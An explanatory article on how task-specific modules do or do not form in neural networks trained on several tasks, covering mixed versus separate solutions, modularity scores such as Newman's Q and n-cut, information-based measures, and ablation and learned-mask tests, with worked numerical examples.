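# How separate modules form in a network trained on several independent tasks, and why shared parts and robustness blur them

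## One network, several tasks: what counts as a module

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small calculating units, joined by connections whose strengths change as the network learns. Engineers often train one network to do several tasks, which are sometimes unrelated. The units and connections may then divide into groups that each serve one task, or the same units may serve all of them. A module is a group that serves one task and can be removed with little harm to the other tasks. Modules have long puzzled researchers who study evolution. Living things have distinct organs and gene circuits, yet computer simulations of evolution almost always produce designs that can't be separated into modules, as Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues noted in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009).

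People who want to understand a trained network usually start by splitting it into parts, and people who want to edit it need a part they can change without breaking the rest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that modules would be good parts for both purposes. Single units and whole layers are poor ones, it says, because a unit tends to respond to several unrelated things and a layer is too coarse.

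### Units, weights and learning

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds the results and its own constant, the bias. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (Café de Miranda, de Lima and Farias, 2025) uses four measurements of a flower (5.1, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2) as an example. With weights of 1, 0, 0.5 and −0.3 and a bias of 0.5, the total is 5.1 + 0 + 0.7 − 0.06 + 0.5 = 6.24. The second measurement has a weight of zero, so it affects the total no more than if it were not connected to the unit.

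Most units then apply a fixed function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) explains it for beginners. A unit that skips this step is linear. A unit's output is called its activation. Units are arranged in layers, with the data in the input layer, the answers in the output layer, and one or more hidden layers in between.

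Training uses a loss, a score for how wrong the network's answers are. It is often the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Suppose a linear unit has a single weight of 1 and should turn an input of 2 into 6. It outputs 2, so the loss is (6 − 2)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is −16, so increasing the weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. Gradient descent repeatedly updates every weight at once in this way. Simulated evolution doesn't use slopes. It copies a population of networks, changes some weights at random, and keeps the copies with the best scores. In their plain forms, both methods score a network only on its outputs, not on its internal structure.

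### Several tasks at once

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) use a typical set-up in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*. Their network received two binary numbers, a and b, and had to compute five results: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). All five tasks shared the same inputs and three hidden layers of 300 units, but each task had its own block of output units.

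Gradient descent needs a single number to lower, so the usual practice is to add the tasks' losses together. *An Information-theoretic Multi-task Representation Learning Framework for Natural Language Understanding* (2025) gives the standard form, a weighted sum:

L = λ₁ℓ₁ + λ₂ℓ₂ + … + λₙℓₙ

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on task 1 and λ₁ is how much that task counts. *Tri-MTL* (2025), on a network that classifies lung sounds and diagnoses respiratory disease, describes the plain sum of the losses and notes that slopes from different tasks act on the same shared weights. If one task's slope pushes a weight up and another's pushes it down, the weight moves by the net amount, which may suit neither task.

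That is one form of interference, the harm that learning, running or damaging one task does to another through shared components. A shared component is any input, unit, layer, connection or output that two or more tasks use. The designer partly decides how much the tasks share. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, gave each of four tasks its own input and output, so the tasks shared only the hidden layers. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two groups of units and tried several arrangements, including some where each group received one of two images of handwritten digits and some where both groups received both images.

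Two tasks are independent if one can compute the correct output of each without any information or intermediate result from the other. The four tasks of Qian and colleagues qualify, since each output depends only on its own input. Kashtan and colleagues define a modular goal by this stricter condition, which requires separate inputs. Tasks can also be independent when they share inputs. For example, a² and b² are independent even when the same network receives both numbers.

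The rule a(a + b) is different because it shares steps with other tasks. The natural way to compute it starts with a + b, which is the answer to another task. The alternative is to add a² and ab, which are also answers to other tasks. Reusing these steps is not a flaw in the network.

Some tasks are almost independent. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), the network sees two digits and must report one of them if both are odd or both are even, and the other if not. Each half of the network can recognise its own digit alone, but the halves must then exchange one bit, which represents whether a digit is odd or even.

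Independence in this sense is computational, so two tasks can be independent even if their inputs are correlated in the data, as horses and green backgrounds often are. It is a property of the tasks and doesn't determine how a particular network solves them.

### Modules in the wiring and modules in the work

Structural modularity means that units form groups with dense connections within them and few between them, which is visible in a wiring diagram. A network is functionally modular when the groups do different things, and above all when different things fail as each group is removed. Béna and Goodman list "separate modifiability" as one mark of a functional module, meaning that impairing the module should leave the others working.

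The standard test for modules is ablation, which means silencing chosen units, connections or directions of activity and measuring what the network can no longer do. The most convincing result is a double dissociation, where removing group A harms only task A and removing group B harms only task B. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, borrow this method from neuroscience, where researchers use it to study damaged brains. A network is entangled when its units or connections serve several tasks, so that removing any group harms more than one task.

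A network's wiring alone doesn't show which parts count as modules. Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation in networks whose two halves had few connections between them, unless those connections were very scarce.

### Mixing and unmixing

A network with two inputs, two linear hidden units and two outputs is enough to show what entanglement is. Its two tasks are about as independent as tasks can be. Task 1 is to copy the first input, y₁ = x₁, and task 2 is to copy the second, y₂ = x₂.

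In the separate solution, each hidden unit copies one input, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and each output copies one hidden unit. In the mixed solution, the hidden units hold the sum and the difference:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂

The outputs then recover the inputs as half the sum and half the difference of the hidden units:

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/2

With inputs of 3 and 1, the mixed network's hidden units hold 4 and 2, and its outputs are (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Ablation can distinguish the two networks even though their outputs are correct, and therefore identical, for every input.

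| Network | Task 1 output (correct: 3) | Task 2 output (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, intact | 3 | 1 |
| Separate, h₁ silenced | 0 | 1 |
| Separate, h₂ silenced | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed, intact | 3 | 1 |
| Mixed, h₁ silenced | 1 | −1 |
| Mixed, h₂ silenced | 2 | 2 |

The separate network shows a double dissociation, whereas silencing either unit in the mixed network damages both tasks. The total squared error from silencing a unit is the same in both networks if the inputs vary independently around zero with equal spread. Silencing h₁ in the separate network then removes task 1's whole signal and leaves task 2 unaffected. In the mixed network, it makes both outputs miss by (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each task has half the squared error that task 1 has in the separate network.

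In the mixed network, h₁ + h₂ always equals 2x₁, and h₁ − h₂ always equals 2x₂. The two tasks are therefore separate in the hidden layer, but each corresponds to a combination of units rather than a single unit. Such a combination is a direction in the layer's activity, and a set of directions is a subspace. Directions can be silenced too. Removing the part of the activity that h₁ and h₂ have in common turns 4 and 2 into 1 and −1, and the outputs become 0 and 1, so task 1 is lost and task 2 is unaffected. Removing the part in which they differ turns 4 and 2 into 3 and 3, and the outputs become 3 and 0, so only task 2 is lost. This is a double dissociation, even though both units contribute to both tasks. Saha and colleagues describe such modules as "rotated off the coordinate axes".

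This result is unsurprising in such a small network. If two linear hidden units solve both tasks, some pair of directions must separate the tasks, however unevenly the units mix them, because otherwise the outputs could not recover the inputs. A test that accepts any pair of directions will therefore always pass here. It can fail in larger, nonlinear networks, so its result there provides some information.

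### Why good performance does not select modules

The hidden units could hold combinations other than the sum and the difference, such as 3x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ − 5x₂. The second layer can undo the mixing exactly as long as neither combination is a multiple of the other.

Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, state the general case. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the first and second layers, copying every input to its own output requires W₂W₁ = I, the identity matrix. Any invertible W₁ works if W₂ is its inverse. The solutions that keep the tasks separate are those in which each hidden unit takes just one input. They have measure zero among all solutions, so a solution picked at random has probability zero of being one of them.

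Counting the weights shows why. With two tasks, W₁ has four weights, and a separate solution needs two of them to be exactly zero. With n tasks and n hidden units, n² − n of the n² weights must be zero, which is 12 out of 16 for four tasks and 90 out of 100 for ten.

Separate first layers have measure zero only if the cross-task weights must be exactly zero, which is a slightly unfair requirement. Suppose instead that each first-layer weight is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and that any weight within 0.1 of zero counts as zero. Roughly one first layer in 50 then passes as separate for two tasks, compared with about one in 40 billion for four tasks, even after allowing for the 24 ways of assigning tasks to units. The 0.1 cutoff is made up, and changing it would change these figures but not the trend.

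Many training methods favor small weights, but in this example that preference doesn't decide between the separate and mixed solutions. The squares of the weights add up to 4 in the separate solution and 5 in the mixed one, but dividing the mixed solution's first-layer weights by √2 and multiplying its second-layer weights by √2 reduces its total to 4. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove the general result for two-layer linear networks that even the solutions with the smallest weights are determined only up to a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer.

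A preference for small weights can even favour mixing the tasks. Kashtan and colleagues consider two inputs connected directly to two outputs, and a goal that consists of a single example, in which inputs of 1 and 1 should give outputs of 1 and 1. Copying each input to its own output meets this goal with squared weights that add up to 2. Making each output the average of both inputs also meets it, with squared weights that add up to only 1. The single example doesn't distinguish the two tasks, so a preference for small weights selects the mixed solution.

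Linear units exaggerate the freedom. In a ReLU network, one generally cannot rotate a hidden layer and undo the rotation in the next, because the ReLU is applied in between. Some of the exact substitutions that Braun and colleagues list for such networks, such as swapping two units or duplicating one, do not mix tasks. But mixed solutions still exist. Two ReLU units can carry the positive and negative parts of x₁ + x₂, and two more can do the same for x₁ − x₂, so four units can reproduce the sum-and-difference trick. A lot of freedom also remains in practice. Braun and colleagues took a trained ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activity until the activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label in the training set.

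Nobody has an exact count of the solutions for nonlinear networks in general, and Braun and colleagues regard a full description of them as intractable even with two layers. Indirect evidence suggests that modular solutions are rare, as in the linear case. Qian and colleagues call them "vanishing subspaces" of the possible solutions, and their nonlinear networks mixed the four independent functions unless the training included noise that grew with a unit's activity. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023), in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, study networks of on-off units. Eight units allow about 10⁴⁰ configurations, and only a vanishing fraction of these are modular and error-correcting.

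Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, also found many networks that performed well without being modular, which helps explain why evolution does not produce modules when selection is for performance alone. Starting from a modular design does not help much either. Kashtan and colleagues observe that so many possible changes link one module to another that evolution nearly always finds one that raises fitness, and the network loses its modularity.

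So when a network divides by task, something besides its performance must have selected that division. The cause can be as simple as how mutations change the weights. Friedlander and colleagues evolved two-layer linear networks on the copying goal. When mutations added random numbers to the weights, the networks reached the best possible fitness but stayed mixed. When mutations instead multiplied the weights by random numbers, so that weights near zero tended to stay near zero, the networks solved the same goal with one hidden unit per task.

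## Measuring separation from connections and activity

To find out what makes a network divide by task, researchers need a score for how far it has divided. Some scores come from ablation, while others use only the network's weights or its activity on ordinary inputs. Scores of the second kind take little compute, but a high one doesn't always mean that the tasks are separate.

### Newman's Q

Q treats the network as a graph, with units as points and connections as links. For a given division of the units into groups, it compares the share of links inside groups with the share expected by chance. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) gives the form that Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004:

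Q = Σₖ (eₖ − aₖ²)

Here eₖ is the share of all links that lie inside group k. Every link has two ends, and aₖ is the share of all link ends that belong to units in group k. If someone cut every link in half and rejoined the halves at random, a link would have both ends in group k with probability about aₖ². This shuffle keeps each unit's number of links the same, a condition Newman sets in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* (2006). A group therefore can't score well just because its units have many links.

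If six units form two separate triangles, each triangle has three of the six links and half of the link ends, so Q = 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. Adding a single link between the triangles lowers Q to 2 × (3/7 − 0.25) = 0.357, because each triangle then has three of the seven links and still half of the ends.

Béna and Goodman note that the highest possible Q is 1 − 1/g for g equal groups, so two perfectly separate modules score 0.5 and ten score 0.9. A network with a Q of 0.6 therefore isn't necessarily better separated than one with a Q of 0.5.

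In a trained network the groups are usually unknown, so a program searches for the division with the highest Q. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses a greedy search on recurrent networks, whose units feed back to one another. The search starts with every unit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that raise Q most when combined, until no merger raises Q.

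Picking the division with the highest Q inflates the score. A ring of 100 units, each linked to its two neighbours, has no modules in any ordinary sense. But if we cut it into ten arcs of ten units, each arc has 9% of the links and 10% of the link ends, so Q = 10 × (0.09 − 0.01) = 0.8. Random graphs can also have a very high Q by chance. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) therefore treats the best division as meaningful only if its Q is noticeably higher than the maximum expected for a random graph of the same size.

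Real weights also differ in size and sign. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) drops the signs and adds the weights in the two directions between each pair of units. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) applies Q to mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many sub-networks called experts. It links experts that are often active together and keeps the strongest 10% of links, then repeats the analysis with 5%, 15% and 20%. This check is sensible because the cutoff can change the result. If the link between the two triangles is the weakest of the seven, discarding it raises Q from 0.357 back to 0.5.

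A bigger problem is that Q contains no information about tasks. In Béna and Goodman's two-digit networks, Q = ½(1 − p)/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of possible connections that exist between the two dense groups of 100 units. One of their tests of specialisation measured how similar a group's activity remained when only the other group's digit changed. Specialisation on this test began to rise only above a Q of 0.49, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction exist. At a Q of 0.35, 70% of the maximum, the networks showed little or no specialisation on any of three tests.

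*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why modular wiring may not produce modular function. The modularity score Q counts only direct connections, but signals travel along paths of several steps. Modules in the wiring therefore become functional modules only if those longer paths also stay within the modules.

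### Cutting the graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used a different score, the normalised cut or n-cut:

n-cut = Σₖ (weight of the links leaving group k) / (total weight of the link ends in group k)

A lower n-cut means better separation. The separate triangles have an n-cut of 0, and the joined triangles have an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.286. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link weight that crosses its boundary, which is 1/7, or about 14%, for the joined triangles.

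Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is too slow for large networks, so Filan and colleagues approximated it with spectral clustering. This method uses the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix L = I − D⁻¹A, where A holds the link weights and D holds each unit's total link weight. If we assign a number to every unit, multiplying by L replaces each unit's number with that number minus the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.

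An eigenvector is an assignment of numbers to units that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If every unit in one separate triangle has the number 1 and every unit in the other has 0, no unit differs from its neighbours, so the eigenvalue is 0. A graph has one zero eigenvalue for each disconnected piece. The eigenvalues of the two separate triangles are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Once a link joins them, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63. The eigenvector for 0.20 is positive throughout one triangle and negative throughout the other, so its signs still identify the two groups. To find k groups, spectral clustering takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses their entries as coordinates for each unit, and groups units that lie close together.

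The number of eigenvalues below the largest gap also gives a count of modules. In the joined triangles, the largest gap is between the second eigenvalue, 0.20, and the third, 1.17, so the count is two. The ring of 100 units, for which Q was misleading, has no comparable gap, because its eigenvalues rise from 0 to 2 in steps of at most 0.063.

Qian and colleagues used this gap to check whether their networks had separated the four functions. They compared units in the same layer by the similarity of their incoming weights, ignoring signs, and built the Laplacian from those similarities. In a layer of 32 units that handles four tasks separately, four eigenvalues should be near 0 and the other 28 near 1. Only the networks trained with activity-dependent noise had a pronounced gap after the fourth eigenvalue.

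This version can miss modules that are directions rather than units. In the network whose two hidden units hold x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the units' incoming weights differ only in sign. The eigenvalues are 0 and 1, so this version counts one module, even though two directions in the layer separate the tasks perfectly.

### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Any network with uneven weights has some division with a fairly low n-cut, so Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. The main networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and classified handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing. After ordinary training, the researchers pruned each network until 90% of its weights were zero, then divided it into 12 groups.

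Some networks also trained with dropout, which silences randomly chosen units at each step. Others had a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) or on their squares (L2). These are the results for digits after pruning:

| Training | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled (average) | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
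| L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Networks trained with and without dropout were both reliably more separated than chance, and dropout tripled the margin. The separation was still slight. With dropout, about 70% of a typical group's link weight crossed its boundary, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies and about 86% in untrained networks. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, calls trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In that version, five of ten networks trained without dropout on a harder set of photographs were less separated than all of their shuffled copies.

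N-cut can be misleadingly low when a few small groups of units have almost no connections to the rest of the network. Filan and colleagues sometimes found n-cuts near zero for this reason in networks trained with an L2 penalty, so they discarded those networks and trained new ones. Similar fragments may explain why the shuffled L1 networks scored so low.

The result also depends on the number of groups. In a check with pruned networks trained with and without dropout, at least 37 of 40 beat all of their 320 shuffles when divided into four, seven or ten groups, but none did when divided into two. This is a problem for using n-cut to find the two halves of a two-task network.

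The separation seems to come from learning something, even if it is meaningless, since gradient descent alone did not produce it. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on too many randomly labelled random images to memorise, the n-cuts stayed within the untrained range before pruning and matched those of the shuffled networks after it. With only 3,000 random images, networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions.

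Filan and colleagues tested whether separation comes from doing independent tasks by training networks on images that each contained two pictures side by side. In one dataset, both pictures belonged to the same class, and the network had to name that class. In the other, it had to add the two class numbers and give the last digit of the sum, so it needed to recognise each picture on its own. With handwritten digits, the pruned networks that had to add were 0.72 below their shuffles, compared with 0.11 for those that only named the shared class. With clothing, the difference was much smaller, 0.41 compared with 0.35.

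Another experiment mixed handwritten digits with images whose vertical lines the network had to count. If different regions handled different kinds of input, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either dataset alone. Without dropout, the n-cut was 8.88 for digits, 7.36 for lines, and 7.96 or 8.26 for the mixture, depending on whether the two kinds of image shared answer classes. This was the experiment closest to training on two unrelated tasks, and it showed no sign of extra separation. However, the line images were artificial, and the authors doubt that the result generalises.

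Other architectures gave mixed results. Small convolutional networks, which slide filters across an image, never beat all of their shuffles after pruning. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, each beat at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but sometimes by very little. One scored 4.13, where lower means more separated, while its shuffles averaged 4.19.

N-cut uses only weights, so none of this shows what the groups do. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) examined this in image classifiers and concluded that partitioning can find groups of units with specialised, human-understandable functions.

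### Which task moves a unit

Activity offers a more direct link to the tasks. The fractional task variance of a unit compares how much its activity varies across the inputs of task A with how much it varies across the inputs of task B:

FTV = (var_A − var_B) / (var_A + var_B)

A unit that responds only to task A scores 1, and one that responds only to task B scores −1. A unit with a variance of 0.9 for task A and 0.1 for task B scores 0.8. If a network has separate groups of units for the two tasks, a histogram of its units' scores has peaks at both ends. A single peak around zero means that most units respond to both tasks about equally.

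When a network performs both tasks at once, one can compute each hidden unit's fractional task variance by varying one task's input while holding the other's fixed. The scores are 1 and −1 in the network that copies x₁ and x₂ through separate hidden units, but both are 0 in its sum-and-difference counterpart. The measure therefore detects modules made of units but not modules made of directions. To test whether individual units are special, one can rotate the layer's activity at random and recompute the scores. If their histogram hardly changes, the units separate the tasks no better than arbitrary directions do.

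The score is a ratio, so it doesn't reflect the size of the response. A nearly silent unit with variances of 0.0001 and 0 scores 1, just like a unit with variances of 10 and 0, so it makes sense to exclude units with tiny total variance. Even a large variance doesn't prove that a unit matters to the task, since later layers may not use its activity.

### What drives a unit and what it affects

Units can therefore belong together because the same inputs drive them or because they affect the same outputs. Suppose a network has four hidden units, where h₁ and h₂ copy x₁ while h₃ and h₄ copy x₂. Output 1 uses h₁ and h₃, and output 2 uses h₂ and h₄. Grouping the units by input gives {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, while grouping them by output gives {h₁, h₃} and {h₂, h₄}, and both groupings are valid.

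Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether this happens in trained networks. They trained over 300 networks to classify handwritten digits and measured the similarity of every pair of hidden units in a layer in four ways:

- whether the units' activities vary together across images (upstream)
- whether the same small changes to an image affect both (upstream)
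- whether small changes in the two units affect the final outputs in the same way (downstream)
- whether the effect of one unit on the loss depends on the activity of the other (downstream)

They calculated each measure with and without normalising it for the size of the units' responses, which gave eight versions. For each version, they treated the similarities as link weights and searched for the grouping with the highest Q.

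The upstream measures largely agreed with one another about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Many different groupings can have nearly the same Q, so a disagreement about membership might not mean much. Lange and colleagues checked this by scoring the groups from each measure on the similarities from the others, and found the same split. The split also persisted in wider and deeper networks. Training slightly increased agreement between the two families.

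Digit classification is a weak test of whether independent tasks separate, because all ten answers depend on the same image. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have no meaningful modular solution. If each task instead has its own inputs and outputs, a fully separate network would have the same upstream and downstream groups, so a difference between them would be a sign of mixing.

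Dropout raised Q sharply, especially on the upstream measures, and far more than L1 or L2 penalties did. Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading each function over many units. They were also wrong, to some degree, in expecting L2 penalties to have almost no effect, L1 penalties to raise Q clearly, and all eight measures to agree.

As dropout increased, the number of groups barely changed, but the units within each group became near-copies of one another. This raises Q because it makes units more similar to others in their group than to units elsewhere. Lange and colleagues say this has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense, and suggest it may also explain the low n-cuts that Filan and colleagues found with dropout. The effect on Q was much weaker in wider networks, but still present. A high Q is therefore poor evidence that a network trained with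 dropout has separated its tasks.

### Following the information

Measures from information theory can detect information about a task even when no single unit holds it. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a digit with ten equally likely values has about 3.3. The information X carries about Y is I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H is entropy.

Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, define fragmentation as the size of the smallest set of units that carries enough information about a feature Y:

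F = the smallest |S| for which I(S;Y) ≥ θH(Y)

The threshold θ is the fraction of Y's entropy that the set must account for, so θ = 1 means perfect prediction. Bohm and colleagues evolved small networks of logic gates that had to repeat a stream of bits after five different delays. In some networks, a single memory unit predicted each output, so every output had a fragmentation of 1. In another, predicting one output required two units, neither of which carried any information about it alone, so a search that tested units one at a time would miss both. This happens, for example, if the output is 1 exactly when the two units differ.

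Fragmentation measures how widely a task's information is spread across units, not whether tasks share units. A task that needs three units is still modular if no other task uses them. To check for sharing, one has to compare the sets of units for different tasks. Bohm and colleagues lay these out in a matrix with one row per output and one column per possible set. Eight memory units give 255 columns, and each extra unit roughly doubles the number. A set may also predict an output merely because its activity matches that of the units that produce the output.

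Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, address both problems. Their relay information is the information that passes from input to output through a group of hidden units R, given the state of all the other hidden units:

I_R = I(input; output; R | other hidden units)

Relay information for a set of hidden units, R, excludes anything that the other units already supply. Hintze and Adami simplify each unit's activity to on or off, and calculate relay information separately for each digit that the network must recognise. They then search greedily, starting with all hidden units in R and repeatedly removing the one whose loss leaves the most relay information, until one unit is left. For 20 units, this takes 210 calculations and about 30 seconds, whereas testing every possible set takes more than a million calculations and 24 hours. Fewer than 0.9%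 of all possible sets carried more information than the ones the search found.

The method was tested on two networks, each with 20 hidden units. One learned all ten digits together. The other was a composite of ten specialists, each with two hidden units and trained to recognise a single digit. In the composite, the method correctly identified the pair of units for each digit. In the network trained on all ten digits, the information about each digit was spread over many units in no clear pattern, and any modules would have overlapped heavily. Because the method found the modules in the composite, its failure to find them in the other network suggests that network had no clearly separate modules.

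Redundancy can still make the search's result arbitrary. Suppose three units carry all the information about a digit and two others carry the same information. Removing any one of the five loses nothing, so the search may return either the pair or the trio. In the network trained on everything, many units that relayed information were not essential, which suggests that such duplication was common. Relay information also predicted the damage from silencing units less well in that network, explaining at least 45% of the variation, compared with at least 75% in the composite.

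## Measuring separation and interference by damage

Scores based on weights or activity can help identify which groups to ablate. An ablation table then records the damage, with a row for each group removed and a column for each task tested. The table below uses invented numbers for two networks. When intact, both get 95% of answers right on tasks A and B, and guessing would get 10%.

| Group removed | Clean network: A | Clean network: B | Entangled network: A | Entangled network: B |
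|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Group 1 | 20% | 93% | 45% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 94% | 25% | 50% | 40% |

In the clean network, removing group 1 lowers performance by 75 points on task A and only 2 on task B, while removing group 2 lowers it by 70 points on task B and only 1 on task A. This pattern is called a double dissociation. In the entangled network, removing either group lowers performance on both tasks by 45 to 55 points. The harm to B from removing A's group, and to A from removing B's group, directly measures interference.

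One row is not enough to show separation, because task A may be more fragile. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes networks that learned both regular and irregular mappings. The networks lost the irregular mappings first, whether the damage removed units, removed connections, shrank all the weights or added noise to them.

Two rows can also be misleading. Suppose removing group 1 leaves A at 60% and B at 80%, while removing group 2 leaves A at 30% and B at 10%. Each removal hurts a different task more, as in a double dissociation, but removing group 2 is worse for both tasks. The two groups could therefore be a small and a large piece of one shared resource that the tasks use differently. Ruling this out requires comparing results within each column as well, to check that performance on each task drops most when its own group is removed.

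Small networks produce double dissociations by accident, because a single unit can matter enough to act as a module. Bullinaria found that these accidents disappeared in larger networks, but that avoiding them can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and attributes them to the tails of its bell-shaped performance distribution. Anyone who tries many lesions and reports the most striking pair will find an apparent double dissociation, so a fair test compares the reported lesions with lesions to many random groups of units of the same size.

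Even a reliable double dissociation need not mean one module per task. In 1995 Plaut described a network that read both concrete and abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that damage to its feed-forward connections mainly hurt abstract words, while damage to its recurrent connections mainly hurt concrete ones. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but to different degrees. Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is about the word "module".­

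### Needed, or enough on its own

Removing a group tests whether a task needs it, while silencing everything else tests whether the group is enough on its own. The results can differ. If a network has two complete copies of the machinery for task A, either copy is enough, so neither is needed. If tasks A and B share a first layer, both need it, but it isn't enough for either.

Both tests require a group to remove, and in most trained networks nobody knows the groups in advance. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found them by learning a mask, which specifies the weights to keep for one task. They first trained a network on everything and froze its weights. They then gave each weight a number l that sets the probability of keeping it:

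p = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

This probability starts at 0.9 for every weight. At each step, the program randomly keeps or removes each weight according to its probability, runs the remaining network on one task, and adjusts the values of l by gradient descent. The loss is the task's error plus a small multiple of the sum of all the l values, so weights that the task doesn't need become more likely to be removed. Gradient descent needs a slope, which an all-or-nothing choice doesn't have, so the program uses the slope of a smooth approximation. When training ends, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

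The mask must either keep or remove each weight, because rescaling weights might change what the network computes. If the penalty is too small, the mask keeps unnecessary weights and the tasks seem to share more than they do, while too large a penalty removes weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues raised the penalty on the full task until accuracy began to fall, then reduced it slightly.

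### Addition and multiplication

Csordás and colleagues looked for two desirable properties in networks, specialisation (using different weights for different functions) and reuse (using the same weights wherever the same function is needed). To test specialisation, they trained networks to output the last two digits of the sum or product of two two-digit numbers. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. One network was feed-forward, with five layers of 2,000 units, and the other was an LSTM, a recurrent network with units that control what it remembers.

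Here is the accuracy with each mask, and with each mask inverted so that it removes exactly the weights it originally kept. Guessing would give about 1% accuracy.

| Weights kept | Feed-forward: addition | Feed-forward: multiplication | LSTM: addition | LSTM: multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only addition's | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Only multiplication's | 1% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
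| All except addition's | 13% | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| All except multiplication's | 20% | 17% | 1% | 2% |

The masks for addition and multiplication overlap, so removing one task's weights also removes weights that the other needs. The last two rows show the effect: the feed-forward network can hardly add without multiplication's weights, and the LSTM can do almost nothing after either removal. The second and third rows alone would suggest perfect separation, since each set of weights is enough for its own task and useless for the other.

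The overlap was greatest in the input and output layers. A single figure for it would be hard to interpret because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used all of addition's weights, dividing the number of shared weights by the number used by at least one task would give only 1/3.8, or 0.26. Dividing by the number addition uses would give 1. The overlap also varies with network size, and networks too small for their task tend to share more. For these reasons, Csordás and colleagues rely mainly on the damage.

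In a test of reuse, networks learned to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. They could have used one adder for both sums but mostly learned two. Removing the first sum's weights from the feed-forward network left it with 20% accuracy on the first sum and 94% on the second. Removing the second sum's weights left it with 92% on the first and 21% on the second. The networks largely separated these identical functions but failed to separate two different ones, so separation depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on what the functions did.

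To test whether the masks can detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues copied one sum's input and output weights to the other, so that the hidden layers could not distinguish the two sums. The two masks then shared nearly all of the hidden weights.

A harder objection is that the mask might create the mechanism it appears to reveal. If the removed weights are irrelevant, removing them only partly should also be harmless. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that learned masks are very unlikely to pass this test when the partial removals are chosen to do damage. Csordás and colleagues ran a milder version, masking only the early layers or only the late ones. Accuracy fell little in almost every case, but one large feed-forward network did much worse when they masked its early layers. I would trust the masks more as evidence of which weights can do a task than as a description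 of how the intact network does it.

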